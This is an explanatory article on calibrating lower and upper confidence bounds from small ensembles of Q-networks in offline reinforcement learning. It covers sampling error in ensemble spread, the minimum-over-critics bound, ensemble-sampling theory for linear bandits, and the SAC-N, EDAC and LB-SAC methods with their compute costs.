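# Confidence Bounds on Learned Value Functions from Small Ensembles: Calibration, Compute and Out-of-Distribution Reliability

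## What is a confidence bound on a value function, and why use an ensemble to get one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards how to make a series of decisions. Many of its methods use a value function, a learned prediction of how much reward the agent will collect if it takes a given action now and behaves in a given way afterwards. The prediction is a single number, and it can be badly wrong where the agent has little data. A confidence bound allows a margin for that error. The true value should lie above a lower bound, or below an upper bound, with a stated probability. An ordinary neural network outputs no such margin, so researchers commonly train an ensemble of several networks on the same task and measure how much their predictions disagree.

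### The Q-function and the TD update

At each step the agent is in a state s (for a robot, its position and joint angles), takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy, π, is the rule by which it picks actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, in which every further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1:

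G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting makes earlier success count for more. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

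Here E is the average over chance outcomes, and a′ is the action the policy picks in s′. For the best possible policy, a′ is the action with the highest Q.

A three-square corridor, adapted from one of Murphy's examples, shows how an agent learns such a function. Stepping forward off the third square earns 1 and ends the episode, every other move earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. The true values of stepping forward are therefore 1 from the third square, 0.9 from the second and 0.81 from the first. The agent might start with a guess of 0.5 for stepping forward from the second square and 0.8 for stepping forward from the third, its highest guess for that square. It steps from the second square to the third and receives 0. The temporal-difference (TD) target is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent moves its old estimate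 a tenth of the way towards the target, from 0.5 to 0.522. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of guesses, and each update adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between prediction and target.

The target contains another estimate, so an error in one estimate spreads to others. Suppose the agent has never stepped backward from the third square, and it estimates the value of that move as 1.5 when the true value is 0.81. The wrong move now has the highest estimate in the third square, so the target for the second square becomes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is more than the agent can earn on any run through the corridor.

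### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that is still acting in the corridor would soon try the backward step, find that it earns nothing, and lower the guess. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't correct its guess this way. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one where the algorithm has no access to the environment and must learn a policy from a fixed set of transitions recorded under another policy, called the "behaviour policy". The setting is attractive for driving or medicine, where trial and error is dangerous and old records are plentiful.

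The trouble comes from the action a′ in the target. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every state used in training comes from the dataset, while a′ comes from the policy being trained and may not have been recorded in that state. The network still estimates a value for such an out-of-distribution (OOD) action by generalising from other data, and some of these estimates are too high. Training then pushes the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, and so towards the errors, even if the errors average out to zero. For example, if ten untried actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average.

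Offline, nothing corrects the mistake, and each round of updates passes it back to the values of earlier states. Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment on a simulated running robot in which the policy's actual return first rose and then fell sharply as training went on. A larger dataset did not in general prevent the fall, even though it looked like overfitting. They also cite worst-case theory in which errors in the policy's performance compound with a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. This explains why small errors in single steps worry people in this field. Once trained, the policy may also lead the agent into states that the data do not cover.

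One family of remedies keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, object that this rules out unfamiliar actions whether good or bad, including those whose value the network could predict with confidence. The alternative is to estimate how uncertain each prediction is and lower the uncertain ones. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this should work because unfamiliar actions have the most uncertain estimates and introduce the largest errors.

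### Uncertainty about the value, and randomness in the return

A confidence bound on a value function covers epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data and shrinks as more is collected. Returns also vary by chance, and this aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data there is. For example, if a bet pays 0 or 100 on a fair coin flip, the standard deviation of a single payout is always 50. The value of the bet is the average payout, and after 10,000 plays the standard error of that average is only 0.5.

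A confidence bound on a value function is a bound on the mean return. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) show in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* that an agent that explored by an upper bound on the return itself would keep choosing the action with the noisiest return long after it had learned everything it could about that action.

Uncertainty about a value must also include uncertainty about what happens later. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chain of states in which the dataset contains only action a, while the policy of interest switches to action b in the third state. The data describe action a well in the first two states, but its value there is still uncertain because it depends on what b leads to. Suppose several tables of guesses each learn from their own targets, and their guesses for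 b in the third state have a standard deviation of 1. With γ = 0.7, as in the paper, the standard deviation for a will be 0.7 in the second state and 0.49 in the first. A measure of how familiar the current state and action look would miss this uncertainty.

### From disagreement to a bound

An ensemble for this purpose consists of N networks, its members, which start from different random weights and train on the same task. For any state and action they give N estimates, with a mean m and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is the ensemble's spread, and the two bounds follow from it:

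- lower confidence bound (LCB) = m − βσ
- upper confidence bound (UCB) = m + βσ

The multiplier β sets the width of the margin.

Disagreement between ensemble members can indicate where value estimates are uncertain, because training pulls all members towards similar values on the recorded actions. The data constrain them less on other actions, so differences from their random starting points remain. An and colleagues checked this with ten networks on data from a simulated running robot. Throughout training, the spread was larger for random actions than for actions like those in the dataset. Zanger and colleagues report that uncertainty estimates from independently trained value functions correlate well with the true errors. An exact probability distribution over all value functions that fit the data would be more principled, but computing it is infeasible for networks of any substantial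 size. An ensemble is a workable substitute, though it requires storing and updating N networks.

Which bound an agent should use depends on whether it can gather more data. Suppose β is 1, one action has a mean of 10 and a spread of 1, and another has a mean of 12 and a spread of 4. The first action's lower and upper bounds are 9 and 11, and the second's are 8 and 16. An agent that can still gather data should use the upper bound and try the second action, since either the action is very good or the agent learns something. If the dataset is fixed, the agent should take the first action because its lower bound is higher.

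### Calibration and coverage

A confidence bound can be tested by measuring its coverage, which is the fraction of cases in which the true value lies inside the stated interval. For a lower bound, that means at or above the bound. A bound is calibrated when its coverage matches the stated probability. If the spread were the standard deviation of a normal distribution over the true value, β = 1.28 would give a lower bound that holds 90% of the time, but training a few networks does not guarantee that the spread is such a standard deviation.

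A lower bound can be cautious without being calibrated. Suppose an ensemble gives 90% lower bounds for 1,000 state-action pairs, and a tester finds the true values by running the policy from each pair many times in a simulator. A calibrated bound would fail for about 100 of the pairs. If it fails for none, it is cautious, but its stated probability is wrong. Subtracting a million from every estimate would produce a bound that always holds but is uninformative. An agent that ranks actions by this bound would still choose the same actions as one that ranks them by the plain mean, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate doesn't change their order, so an agent's good behaviour is not evidence that its bound is calibrated.

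Overall coverage can also mislead. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 pairs are familiar and 200 are out-of-distribution. A bound that holds for all the familiar pairs but only 100 of the out-of-distribution ones has the stated 90% coverage, yet it fails on half of the pairs for which an offline agent needs it.

Levine and colleagues judged in 2020 that calibrated uncertainty was often very hard to obtain with deep networks. They noted that overly cautious bounds impede learning, while bounds that are too loose let the policy exploit actions whose values are overestimated.

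### The D4RL benchmark

Most offline papers report scores on D4RL rather than coverage. D4RL is a collection of datasets and simulated tasks that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the default benchmark. Two of D4RL's task groups matter most for value ensembles.

In the Gym locomotion tasks, an agent must learn to make a simulated body (hopper, halfcheetah or walker2d) move forward. The agent receives a reward at every step. *MOORL* (2025) describes this reward as depending on forward speed, with a penalty for large control inputs. Each body has several datasets, named for how the data were produced. "Random" data come from an untrained policy. For "medium" data, Fu and colleagues stopped training an agent early and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. "Medium-replay" contains everything that agent had stored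 up to that point, and "medium-expert" combines medium data with expert runs.

The antmaze tasks put a four-legged robot with eight joints into one of three mazes. The reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In the "diverse" datasets, the robot heads from random starting points to random goals. The "play" datasets use hand-picked starting points and goals, which may not include the goal used in the test. An algorithm may therefore have to join a recorded path from A to B to one from B to C. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) adds that a planner steered the robot during data collection, so the recordings cover the mazes narrowly. The value estimate must propagate one distant reward back through many TD targets, and at every step there are unrecorded actions close to the recorded ones.

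To compare tasks, researchers use a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

For locomotion, the expert is a trained agent that a good offline policy can beat, so some scores exceed 100. For antmaze, the reference returns are 0 and 1, so the score is the percentage of test runs that reach the goal; *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 100 runs. Comparing scores from different software requires care. The original datasets depend on simulator versions that are no longer maintained. Younis and colleagues have regenerated the antmaze data and offer separate locomotion datasets with stronger experts (1.49 times the original reference for walker2d). A score of 100 on those locomotion datasets therefore means a higher return.

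The score measures the final policy's undiscounted reward. It does not compare predicted values with true ones, so a policy can score highly even when the bounds are far too low or often fail on actions the policy avoids.

### Where the practice came from

According to *Shared Learning* (2017), ensembles of Q-functions entered deep reinforcement learning with the bootstrapped DQN, which Osband, Blundell and colleagues introduced in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). A DQN, or deep Q-network, is a neural network that learns Q-values by TD updates, at that time mostly for Atari video games. Osband and colleagues split the upper part of the network into ten "heads", each with its own estimates and targets. The agent drew one head at random at the start of each game and followed it to the end, so it explored consistently for many steps. The name refers to the statistical bootstrap,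 in which each estimator receives its own resampled data. On Atari the resampling made little difference, and the researchers let all heads train on the same data. Across 49 games, the agent reached human performance 30% faster on average than an ordinary DQN. It ran only about 20% slower because the heads shared most of the network.

In a test on the game Breakout, a small number of heads gave most of the benefit. Offline, however, An and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds of networks, and 500 for stable learning on the medium hopper data. Levine and colleagues had offered a likely reason the year before. Exploration only requires that the plausible value functions include a good one, even among many bad ones, whereas an offline agent needs the spread to measure how far each estimate can be trusted. Five hundred networks are too many for most uses, and much of the later research tries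 to manage with a handful, often by adding a source of variation that needs less compute. The question is how much calibration and reliability away from the data are lost when fifty or five hundred networks are reduced to five.

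## How accurate is a spread computed from a handful of networks?

Five networks that start from different random weights are a sample of five from all the networks that the same training could produce. Their spread is therefore an estimate, with a sampling error of its own. Let σ be the spread that an infinitely large ensemble would have for a given state and action, and let s be the estimate from N members with values Q₁ to Q_N and mean m:

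s² = [(Q₁ − m)² + … + (Q_N − m)²] / (N − 1)

### The sampling error

If the members' values are normally distributed, (N − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of N − 1 squared standard normal variables. There are N − 1 degrees of freedom because the deviations from m add up to zero, so the others determine the last one.

Networks trained by TD updates might not have normally distributed values, because their training labels contain their own estimates. Zanger and colleagues prove that, over the random starting weights, the values at any set of test points have a joint normal distribution if the hidden layers are infinitely wide and each network trains on its own TD targets, for a fixed policy and in infinitely small steps, until it converges. The chi-squared law for the sample variance then holds. The proof does not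 cover finite networks, which often have only a few hundred units per layer, or the many offline algorithms that train all members on one pooled target. If the values have heavier tails than a normal distribution, s is less accurate than the law implies.

In 90% of ensembles, s lies between 0.42σ and 1.54σ with five networks, and between 0.83σ and 1.16σ with fifty. With two networks, which many standard algorithms train anyway, the range is 0.06σ to 1.96σ, so the gap between them carries very little information about σ for any one action. The relative error of s is roughly 1/√(2(N − 1)), so halving it takes about four times as many networks.

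For example, suppose an action has a mean of 10, σ is 2 and β is 1, so the lower bound should be 8. Even if five members got the mean exactly right, their bound could easily fall between 6.9 and 9.2. With fifty members, it would mostly fall between 7.7 and 8.3. The mean also has an error, with a standard deviation of σ/√N, which is 0.9 for five members and 0.3 for fifty. At N = 5, s also has a small systematic error, averaging 6% below σ. Software that divides by N instead of N − 1, as the NumPy library does by default, lowers s by about another 11%.

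These errors bias an agent that picks the action with the highest lower bound towards actions whose uncertainty the ensemble has underestimated. Suppose ten unfamiliar actions have the same mean and the same σ, and the errors in their spreads are independent. The agent will pick the action with the smallest estimated spread. The median of that smallest estimate is 0.46σ with five members and 0.85σ with fifty. In a real ensemble the same networks evaluate every action, so the errors for similar actions are correlated, which weakens the bias but does not remove it.

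### Widening the bound

The multiplier of 1.28 for a 90% lower bound assumes that the mean m and standard deviation s are known exactly, but with five members both are estimates. If someone trained a sixth network in the same way, its value would fall below m − 1.28s with a probability of about 15% instead of 10%. The error is larger for a 99% bound, which usually uses a multiplier of 2.33. With five members, that bound fails about 5% of the time instead of 1%.

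Student's t distribution corrects for this. The bound becomes

m − t · √(1 + 1/N) · s

where t is the 90% point of the t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom, and the square root allows for the error in m. At N = 5, t is 1.53 and the square root is 1.10, so the multiplier rises from 1.28 to 1.68. For a 99% bound it rises from 2.33 to 4.10. At N = 50 the two multipliers are 1.31 and 2.43, close to the usual ones.

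The corrected bound has the right failure rate only on average over many ensembles, and an agent has just one. Even if that ensemble's mean is exactly right, a new member will fall below the "90%" bound about 24% of the time when s is 0.42σ, and about 0.5% of the time when s is 1.54σ. The wider multiplier is also the same for every action, so it doesn't correct errors in the actions' relative spreads.

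### The minimum over the members

Many offline algorithms never compute a standard deviation. They use the lowest value that any member gives. The practice comes from clipped double Q-learning, which trains two networks and puts the smaller of their estimates into the TD target, and An and colleagues extended it to N networks. They show that the minimum behaves like a lower confidence bound whose multiplier depends on N. If the members' values are draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an approximation by the statistician Royston gives the average minimum:

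E[min] ≈ μ − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) · σ

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The formula gives 1.19 at N = 5 and 1.56 at N = 10. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the exact multiple as an integral. A University of Washington table lists its values as 1.163 at N = 5 and 1.539 at N = 10, so the approximation is good enough for this purpose.

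A simpler rule does not assume normality. When a new member joins N others from the same training procedure, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have the lowest value, so the new one falls below the old minimum with probability 1/(N + 1). The minimum of nine members is therefore a 90% lower bound on a new member's value, and a 99% bound requires 99 members.

| Members N | 90% range of s/σ | Multiplier of s for a 90% bound | Average depth of the minimum below the mean | Chance that a new member falls below the minimum |
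|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42–1.54 | 1.68 | 1.16σ | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 0.61–1.37 | 1.45 | 1.54σ | 1 in 11 |
| 50 | 0.83–1.16 | 1.31 | 2.25σ | 1 in 51 |
| 500 | 0.95–1.05 | 1.28 | 3.04σ | 1 in 501 |

Raising N in such an algorithm makes the estimate less noisy and the bound more pessimistic. An and colleagues found that adding networks increased the penalty on random actions relative to the penalty on actions from the dataset, which helps explain why larger ensembles gave them better policies. But we cannot tell from a test that varies only N whether the benefit came from precision or from pessimism. Greater pessimism doesn't require extra networks, since subtracting about three times the spread of ten networks from their mean gives a bound as pessimistic, on average, as the minimum of 500.

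For normally distributed values, a bound computed from the mean and spread of a handful of networks has a standard error of about 0.8σ, against about 0.37σ for the minimum of 500. With equal numbers of networks, the mean and spread give the less noisy bound. With fifty networks, for example, a bound 2.25σ below the mean has a standard error of 0.27σ if it is computed from the mean and spread, and 0.46σ if it is the minimum. The minimum is a single network's value and does not reflect how the other forty-nine are distributed.

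### Directions in which all members agree

A larger multiplier β does not widen the bound where the members agree exactly. Suppose all N members share d features φ(s, a), such as the outputs of a network's last hidden layer, and member i estimates the value as Qᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ · φ(s, a) with its own weights wᵢ. Its estimate then differs from the ensemble mean by (wᵢ − w̄) · φ(s, a), where w̄ is the average weight vector. The N vectors wᵢ − w̄ add up to zero, so they span at most N − 1 directions. With 256 features and five members, the spread is therefore zero along at least 252 perpendicular directions in feature space, however little data there is.

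This is compatible with the chi-squared law, which applies to an action chosen without regard to the ensemble's errors. The feature vector of such an action almost never lies entirely in the directions where the members agree, and s² is correct on average. But a policy that maximises a lower bound favours actions with a high mean and a small spread. The more freely it can move in feature space, the closer it can get to a direction in which the members agree by chance.

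If N is larger than d, both are large, and σ is the same in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated spread ranges from about (1 − √(d/N))σ in the direction where it is lowest to (1 + √(d/N))σ in the direction where it is highest. With four times as many members as features, the range is 0.5σ to 1.5σ. Keeping the error within 10% in every direction takes about 100 members per feature. For a single direction chosen in advance, about 50 members give a typical error of 10%, regardless of d.

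### Ensemble size in linear bandits

The most exact results on covering d directions come from linear bandits, which are simpler than reinforcement learning because there is no next state and hence no TD target. In each of T rounds, an agent picks an action x, a vector of d numbers, and receives the reward x · θ plus noise, where θ is an unknown vector. Regret is the total expected reward the agent loses by not always taking the best action. If regret grows as √T, the loss per round shrinks towards zero, but if it grows in proportion to T, the agent never learns to act well.

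In Thompson sampling, a standard method, the agent draws one θ each round from its posterior, the probability distribution over θ given the data so far, and takes the action that would be best for that θ. Its regret is at most of order d^(3/2)√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) proposed an approximation for models whose posterior is too hard to compute. The agent keeps N estimates of θ, each started from its own random vector and fitted to its own copy of the rewards with random noise added. Each round, it picks one estimate at random and takes the action that would be best under that estimate, much as the bootstrapped DQN agent follows one head for a game.

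Lu and Van Roy argued that N need grow only as log T times a factor for the number of actions, and they conjectured that the dimension could replace the number of actions. Other researchers later found an error in the proof, which Lu and Van Roy confirmed. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) points out that the only correct guarantee before its own required an ensemble that grew in proportion to T, which defeats the purpose. It proves that an ensemble of order d log T is enough for regret of order d^(5/2)√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) removes the extra factor of d, so an ensemble of the same order now matches the known regret rate of Thompson sampling.

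The factor d log T comes from requiring that, in every direction and every round, at least a tenth of the members exceed the central estimate by a set margin. This ensures that the agent often tries directions that may turn out better than expected. The number of members needed to meet the requirement in a single direction does not depend on d. To cover all directions, the proof places a fine grid of points on the unit sphere. Because data can accumulate very unevenly over T rounds, the grid spacing must shrink roughly as 1/√T. The grid then has about T^(d/2) points, and the required ensemble size grows with the logarithm of that number, which is about (d/2) log T.

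Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, draw new perturbations for all members whenever the amount of data in some direction has roughly doubled, which limits how uneven the data can become between draws. A coarser grid is then enough, and the ensemble size falls to order d log d + d log log T. In a test with d = 30 and T = 10,000, their algorithm used 178 members instead of the 553 given by the older rule, with similar regret and about 30% less running time.

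Both figures leave out the constants in the proofs. The theorem behind the older rule requires 2,000 · d · log(T/δ) members, where δ sets the permitted probability of failure. With the δ used in that test, that is about 1.1 million members. The theorems describe how the ensemble must grow with d and T, while the evidence that a few hundred members are enough at d = 30 comes from the experiment.

Janz and colleagues (2026) also prove that the ensemble cannot be much smaller than d in general. Suppose N is at most d/2 and the agent's action can be any vector of length up to 1. The best action for a member points the same way as its estimate, so the agent's first action lies along one of the N starting vectors. The reward gives information only about that direction. All updated estimates therefore stay within the space that the starting vectors span, and so do all later actions.

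That space has at most half of the d dimensions. For some θ of length 1, the chance that at most half of its squared length lies inside the space is at least 50%. The agent then earns at most 0.71 per round on average, out of a possible 1, and it never improves. This holds for any amount of added noise, so a larger coefficient can't make up for the missing directions. Once the ensemble is large enough to cover them, the paper recommends adding more noise instead of more members, because adding noise takes no extra compute.

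### Why the theory does not transfer directly to deep networks

A Q-network with 256 units in its last layer does not necessarily need more than 128 copies. The lower bound is for a worst case in which the agent can act in every direction of feature space. If the agent must choose from a fixed list, some of those actions may point outside the span of the starting vectors, and the argument no longer applies. Lu and Van Roy tested a problem with 100 inputs and 100 listed actions, where a single artificial neuron determined the rewards. Ten members did better than the best-tuned version of a simple rule that usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Fifty members had regret lower by orders of magnitude. Both ensembles satisfy N ≤ d/2.

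In robot control, actions vary continuously but still cover few directions. The simulated hopper has three motors, so all its actions in a given state form a three-dimensional surface in feature space. Five members agree exactly on an unfamiliar action only if it solves four equations in three unknowns, and usually no solution exists. Near-agreement is much more common. An and colleagues needed hundreds of networks, which they attributed to the members' estimates rising and falling almost together along some directions in action space.

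Deep networks also have no fixed d, because each member learns its own features and these change during training. The labels differ too, because a bandit algorithm learns from observed rewards rather than TD targets. Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári thought their framework should extend to deep learning and reinforcement learning. Hwang and Oh still list nonlinear rewards as future work.

The most important difference for offline learning is that the theorems concern exploration, which requires enough optimistic members but not an accurate spread. An ensemble could satisfy the bandit condition, with a tenth of its members above a threshold, and still estimate σ incorrectly by a factor of two.

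### The infinite ensemble can be wrong too

These calculations measure how closely a small ensemble matches an infinite one, but σ itself may have little to do with the error in the value estimate. In the theorem of Zanger and colleagues, the average prediction is proportional to the recorded rewards, but the covariance does not depend on them. The spread depends on which states and actions are in the data, on the policy's next actions, on γ, and on the network's design and random initialisation. Multiplying every reward by 100 would therefore multiply the true values, the average predictions and the prediction errors by 100 but leave σ unchanged, so a spread that had been the right size would become a hundred times too small.

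Members that train on the same recorded rewards all fit the same noise, so the noise doesn't affect σ and the members can agree on a wrong value. Ensemble sampling prevents this by giving each member its own perturbed copy of the rewards. For a linear bandit with a fixed sequence of actions, Lu and Van Roy show that the members are then independent draws from the exact posterior. Adding members brings that ensemble closer to the correct distribution if its assumptions about the noise and the prior are right. For an ordinary deep ensemble, 500 members would usually determine σ to within about 5%, but only a comparison with actual returns can show how often the true value lies above m − βσ.

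## Why did early methods need hundreds of networks, and how was the number cut?

The ensembles of several hundred networks come from SAC-N, an algorithm that An and colleagues built by making one change to soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is a standard method that trains a policy network, the actor, together with two Q-networks, the critics. SAC-N raises the number of critics from two to N and uses the lowest of their estimates twice. All critics train on the same target,

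y = r + γ · min[ Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′) ]

and the policy learns to pick actions whose lowest estimate is as high as possible. (SAC also adds a small bonus for acting randomly, which the formula leaves out.) Nothing else in the algorithm keeps the policy near the recorded actions.

### What the extra critics did

With two critics, SAC fails on most offline tasks. It averaged a normalised score of 16.2 over 18 locomotion datasets and scored 0.8 on the medium hopper dataset. SAC-N averaged 84.5 over the same 18 datasets and scored 100.3 on medium hopper. The best earlier method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which directly lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, averaged 73.7 when An and colleagues reran it.

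The number of critics varied between tasks. An and colleagues used 10 for halfcheetah, 20 for walker2d (100 on its expert data) and either 200 or 500 for hopper. They chose these numbers from short lists and tried to keep them similar across datasets for the same simulated body, so some are higher than necessary. On the replay datasets, five or fewer critics worked well. Those datasets contain actions from many stages of an agent's training, so the policy probably encounters fewer actions unlike any in the data.

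A large ensemble does not help in this setting without the pessimism. An and colleagues also tested REM, a method that trains on randomly weighted averages of the critics and never takes their minimum. They tried up to 1,000 networks and reported the best result for each dataset, but the average score was 6.2, lower than that of SAC with two critics.

The minimum penalises random actions more than recorded ones, and on the medium halfcheetah data the gap grew as An and colleagues raised N from 3 to 20. This is weaker evidence for large ensembles than it might appear, because the average penalty (the mean of the critics' estimates minus the lowest one) equals the spread of the estimates times a factor that rises with N. Suppose the spread is 1 for recorded actions and 5 for random ones. With five critics the penalties are about 1.2 and 5.8, and with twenty they are about 1.9 and 9.3. The gap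 has grown from 4.6 to 7.5, but the penalty for random actions is still five times the other, so the larger ensemble does not separate the two any better. *UNIQ* (2026) makes this objection to SAC-N, arguing that more critics increase pessimism uniformly, and recommends using the computing time for calibration instead.

### Aligned gradients

To find out why hopper needed so many critics, An and colleagues examined the gradients of the Q-functions with respect to the action. The gradient ∇ₐQⱼ points in the direction where a small change in the action would raise critic j's estimate fastest. If these gradients point the same way for all critics, their estimates will continue to agree as the action moves away from the recorded one.

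Let a be a recorded action on whose value all critics agree, and suppose that each Q-function is nearly linear close to a. For a step of length k in a direction w, the variance of the critics' estimates is

Var[ Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ] ≈ k² · wᵀ Var(∇ₐQⱼ) w

where Var(∇ₐQⱼ) is the covariance matrix of the gradients. The variance is smallest along the eigenvector of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalue. An and colleagues scale every gradient to length 1 and prove a limit on that smallest variance. If the least similar pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of 1 − ε, there is a direction in which the variance is at most

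k² · ε · (N − 1) / (N · |A|)

where |A| is the number of action dimensions, three for the hopper. With ten critics and ε = 0.1, the spread in that direction is at most 0.17k. It would be 0.58k if the gradients pointed evenly in all directions. The factor (N − 1)/N is already 0.9 at ten critics, so raising N barely changes the limit unless the new critics' gradients also point elsewhere.

An example with two action dimensions shows why this is dangerous. Suppose five critics have gradients of length 1 at angles of −20°, −10°, 0°, 10° and 20° to the first axis. A step of length 1 along that axis raises their average estimate by 0.97 and creates a spread of only 0.03. The same step along the second axis leaves the average unchanged and creates a spread of 0.27. The estimates therefore differ least in the direction in which all five critics predict an improvement, and the policy will move in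 that direction. Even the lowest estimate rises by 0.94, so taking the minimum offers almost no protection if the prediction is wrong.

An and colleagues trained SAC-N on medium hopper data with 2 to 500 critics. As N grew, the cosine similarity of the least similar pair fell and the return rose. This correlation is weak evidence, because the lowest similarity falls as the number of pairs grows, even if the added critics are no more diverse than the first ones. The number of pairs grows from 1 with two critics to 124,750 with 500. Changing the alignment directly is a better test.

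### EDAC

The ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC) is SAC-N with an extra term in the critics' loss:

η / (N − 1) · Σ cos(∇ₐQᵢ, ∇ₐQⱼ), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

EDAC computes the term at recorded actions, and the weight η sets how strongly training pushes the gradients apart. The term raises the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues. Raising the smallest eigenvalue would be ideal, but differentiating through an eigenvalue calculation is slow. For gradients of length 1, the sum of the eigenvalues equals 1 minus the squared length of the average gradient. The computation grows only in proportion to N, because the sum over all pairs can be calculated from the sum of the gradients.

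With this term, 50 critics were enough for hopper and 10 for the other two bodies. EDAC's average score of 85.2 was negligibly different from SAC-N's 84.5, but it did as well on hopper with a tenth of the critics. EDAC did much better on one very small dataset, 25 human demonstrations of a robotic hand aligning a pen, where it scored 52.1 with 20 critics and SAC-N scored 9.5 with 100. It did worse on the random hopper data (25.3 against 31.3), where the chosen η was 0, which makes EDAC identical to SAC-N with 50 critics.

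EDAC changes the spread itself to correct a real fault: critics can agree about an unfamiliar action merely because their slopes are alike. However, its added term rewards disagreement around every recorded action, however much data there is nearby. If it fully succeeded, the gradients would point evenly in all directions, and the variance after a step of length k would be k²/|A| everywhere, which depends on the number of motors and not on the data. In practice, the TD loss counteracts the term where the dataset contains many similar actions, so the spread still carries some information about the data. Its size depends on η, which An and colleagues chose by benchmark score, from 0 to 5 for locomotion and from 10 to 1,000 for the robotic hand. This tuning may make the spread better at ranking actions, but there is no reason to expect it to be a calibrated standard deviation.

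### What 500 critics cost

An and colleagues measured time and memory on medium hopper data with one RTX 3090 graphics card. An epoch here is 1,000 gradient steps.

| Method | Critics | Seconds per epoch | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| EDAC | 50 | 30.8 | 1.8 |
| CQL | 2 | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N | 500 | 44.1 | 5.1 |

SAC-N has 250 times as many critics as SAC but needs only about twice the time and four times the memory. The critics don't depend on each other within a step, so the graphics card can process them in parallel. EDAC has a tenth of SAC-N's critics and uses 30% less time and 65% less memory than SAC-N.

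Running critics in parallel saves time only until the graphics card is fully occupied. Beeson and Montana (2023), in *Balancing policy constraint and ensemble size in uncertainty-based offline reinforcement learning*, timed SAC-N on an older card with their own, faster code. Ten thousand steps took 60 seconds with 10 critics, 61 with 20, 142 with 100, 251 with 200 and 588 with 500. Going from 10 to 20 critics added almost no time, but going from 200 to 500, a 2.5-fold increase, made training take 2.3 times as long. At these rates, the three million steps that An and colleagues used would take 5 hours with 10 critics and 49 hours with 500.

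Total training time also depends on how many steps a method needs. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, reran both algorithms on the same type of card and timed how long each took to come within two points of its published score. On medium hopper data, EDAC took 105 minutes and SAC-N took 508. Averaged over the 18 locomotion datasets, however, EDAC was slightly slower, at 184 minutes against 167, because it often needed more steps. EDAC doesn't always use less memory either. On a four-legged robot with larger inputs, ten EDAC critics used 2.85 GB and fifty SAC-N critics used 2.47 GB, because EDAC has to compute every critic's gradient with respect to the action.

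### Larger training batches

Nikulin and colleagues reduced the number of critics by using larger batches, without adding a term to the loss. Their version, LB-SAC, uses 10,000 recorded transitions per gradient step instead of the usual 256, and raises the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, a factor of about six. It used 2 to 8 critics for halfcheetah, 4 to 30 for walker2d and 20 to 50 for hopper. The average score over the 18 datasets was 86.4, and the average time to reach the published score fell to about 50 minutes. Memory use did not fall, because the larger batches take up the space that the critics had occupied. In the worst case LB-SAC needed 5.4 GB, slightly more than SAC-N with 500 critics.

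Nikulin and colleagues tracked the ratio of the ensemble's spread on random actions to its spread on recorded actions during training. The spread on recorded actions settles, while the spread on random actions keeps growing for a very long time. A small ensemble might therefore become as pessimistic as a large one if it trained for longer, and large batches might get it there sooner.

They tested this on two datasets by giving SAC-N and LB-SAC the same number of critics and training SAC-N for ten million steps instead of one million. SAC-N reached the same ratios as LB-SAC, but much later. Raising the learning rate without enlarging the batch did not help, so the batch size matters. Large batches speed up the growth of the spread that SAC-N already has, rather than producing a different or more accurate one.

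The spread for random actions keeps rising during training even though the dataset stays the same, so it can stay calibrated only if the errors in the value estimates grow at the same rate. Otherwise, whether a bound holds with its stated probability depends on when training stops. Nikulin and colleagues tested policies in the simulator at many points during training, which they acknowledge a strictly offline user could not do.

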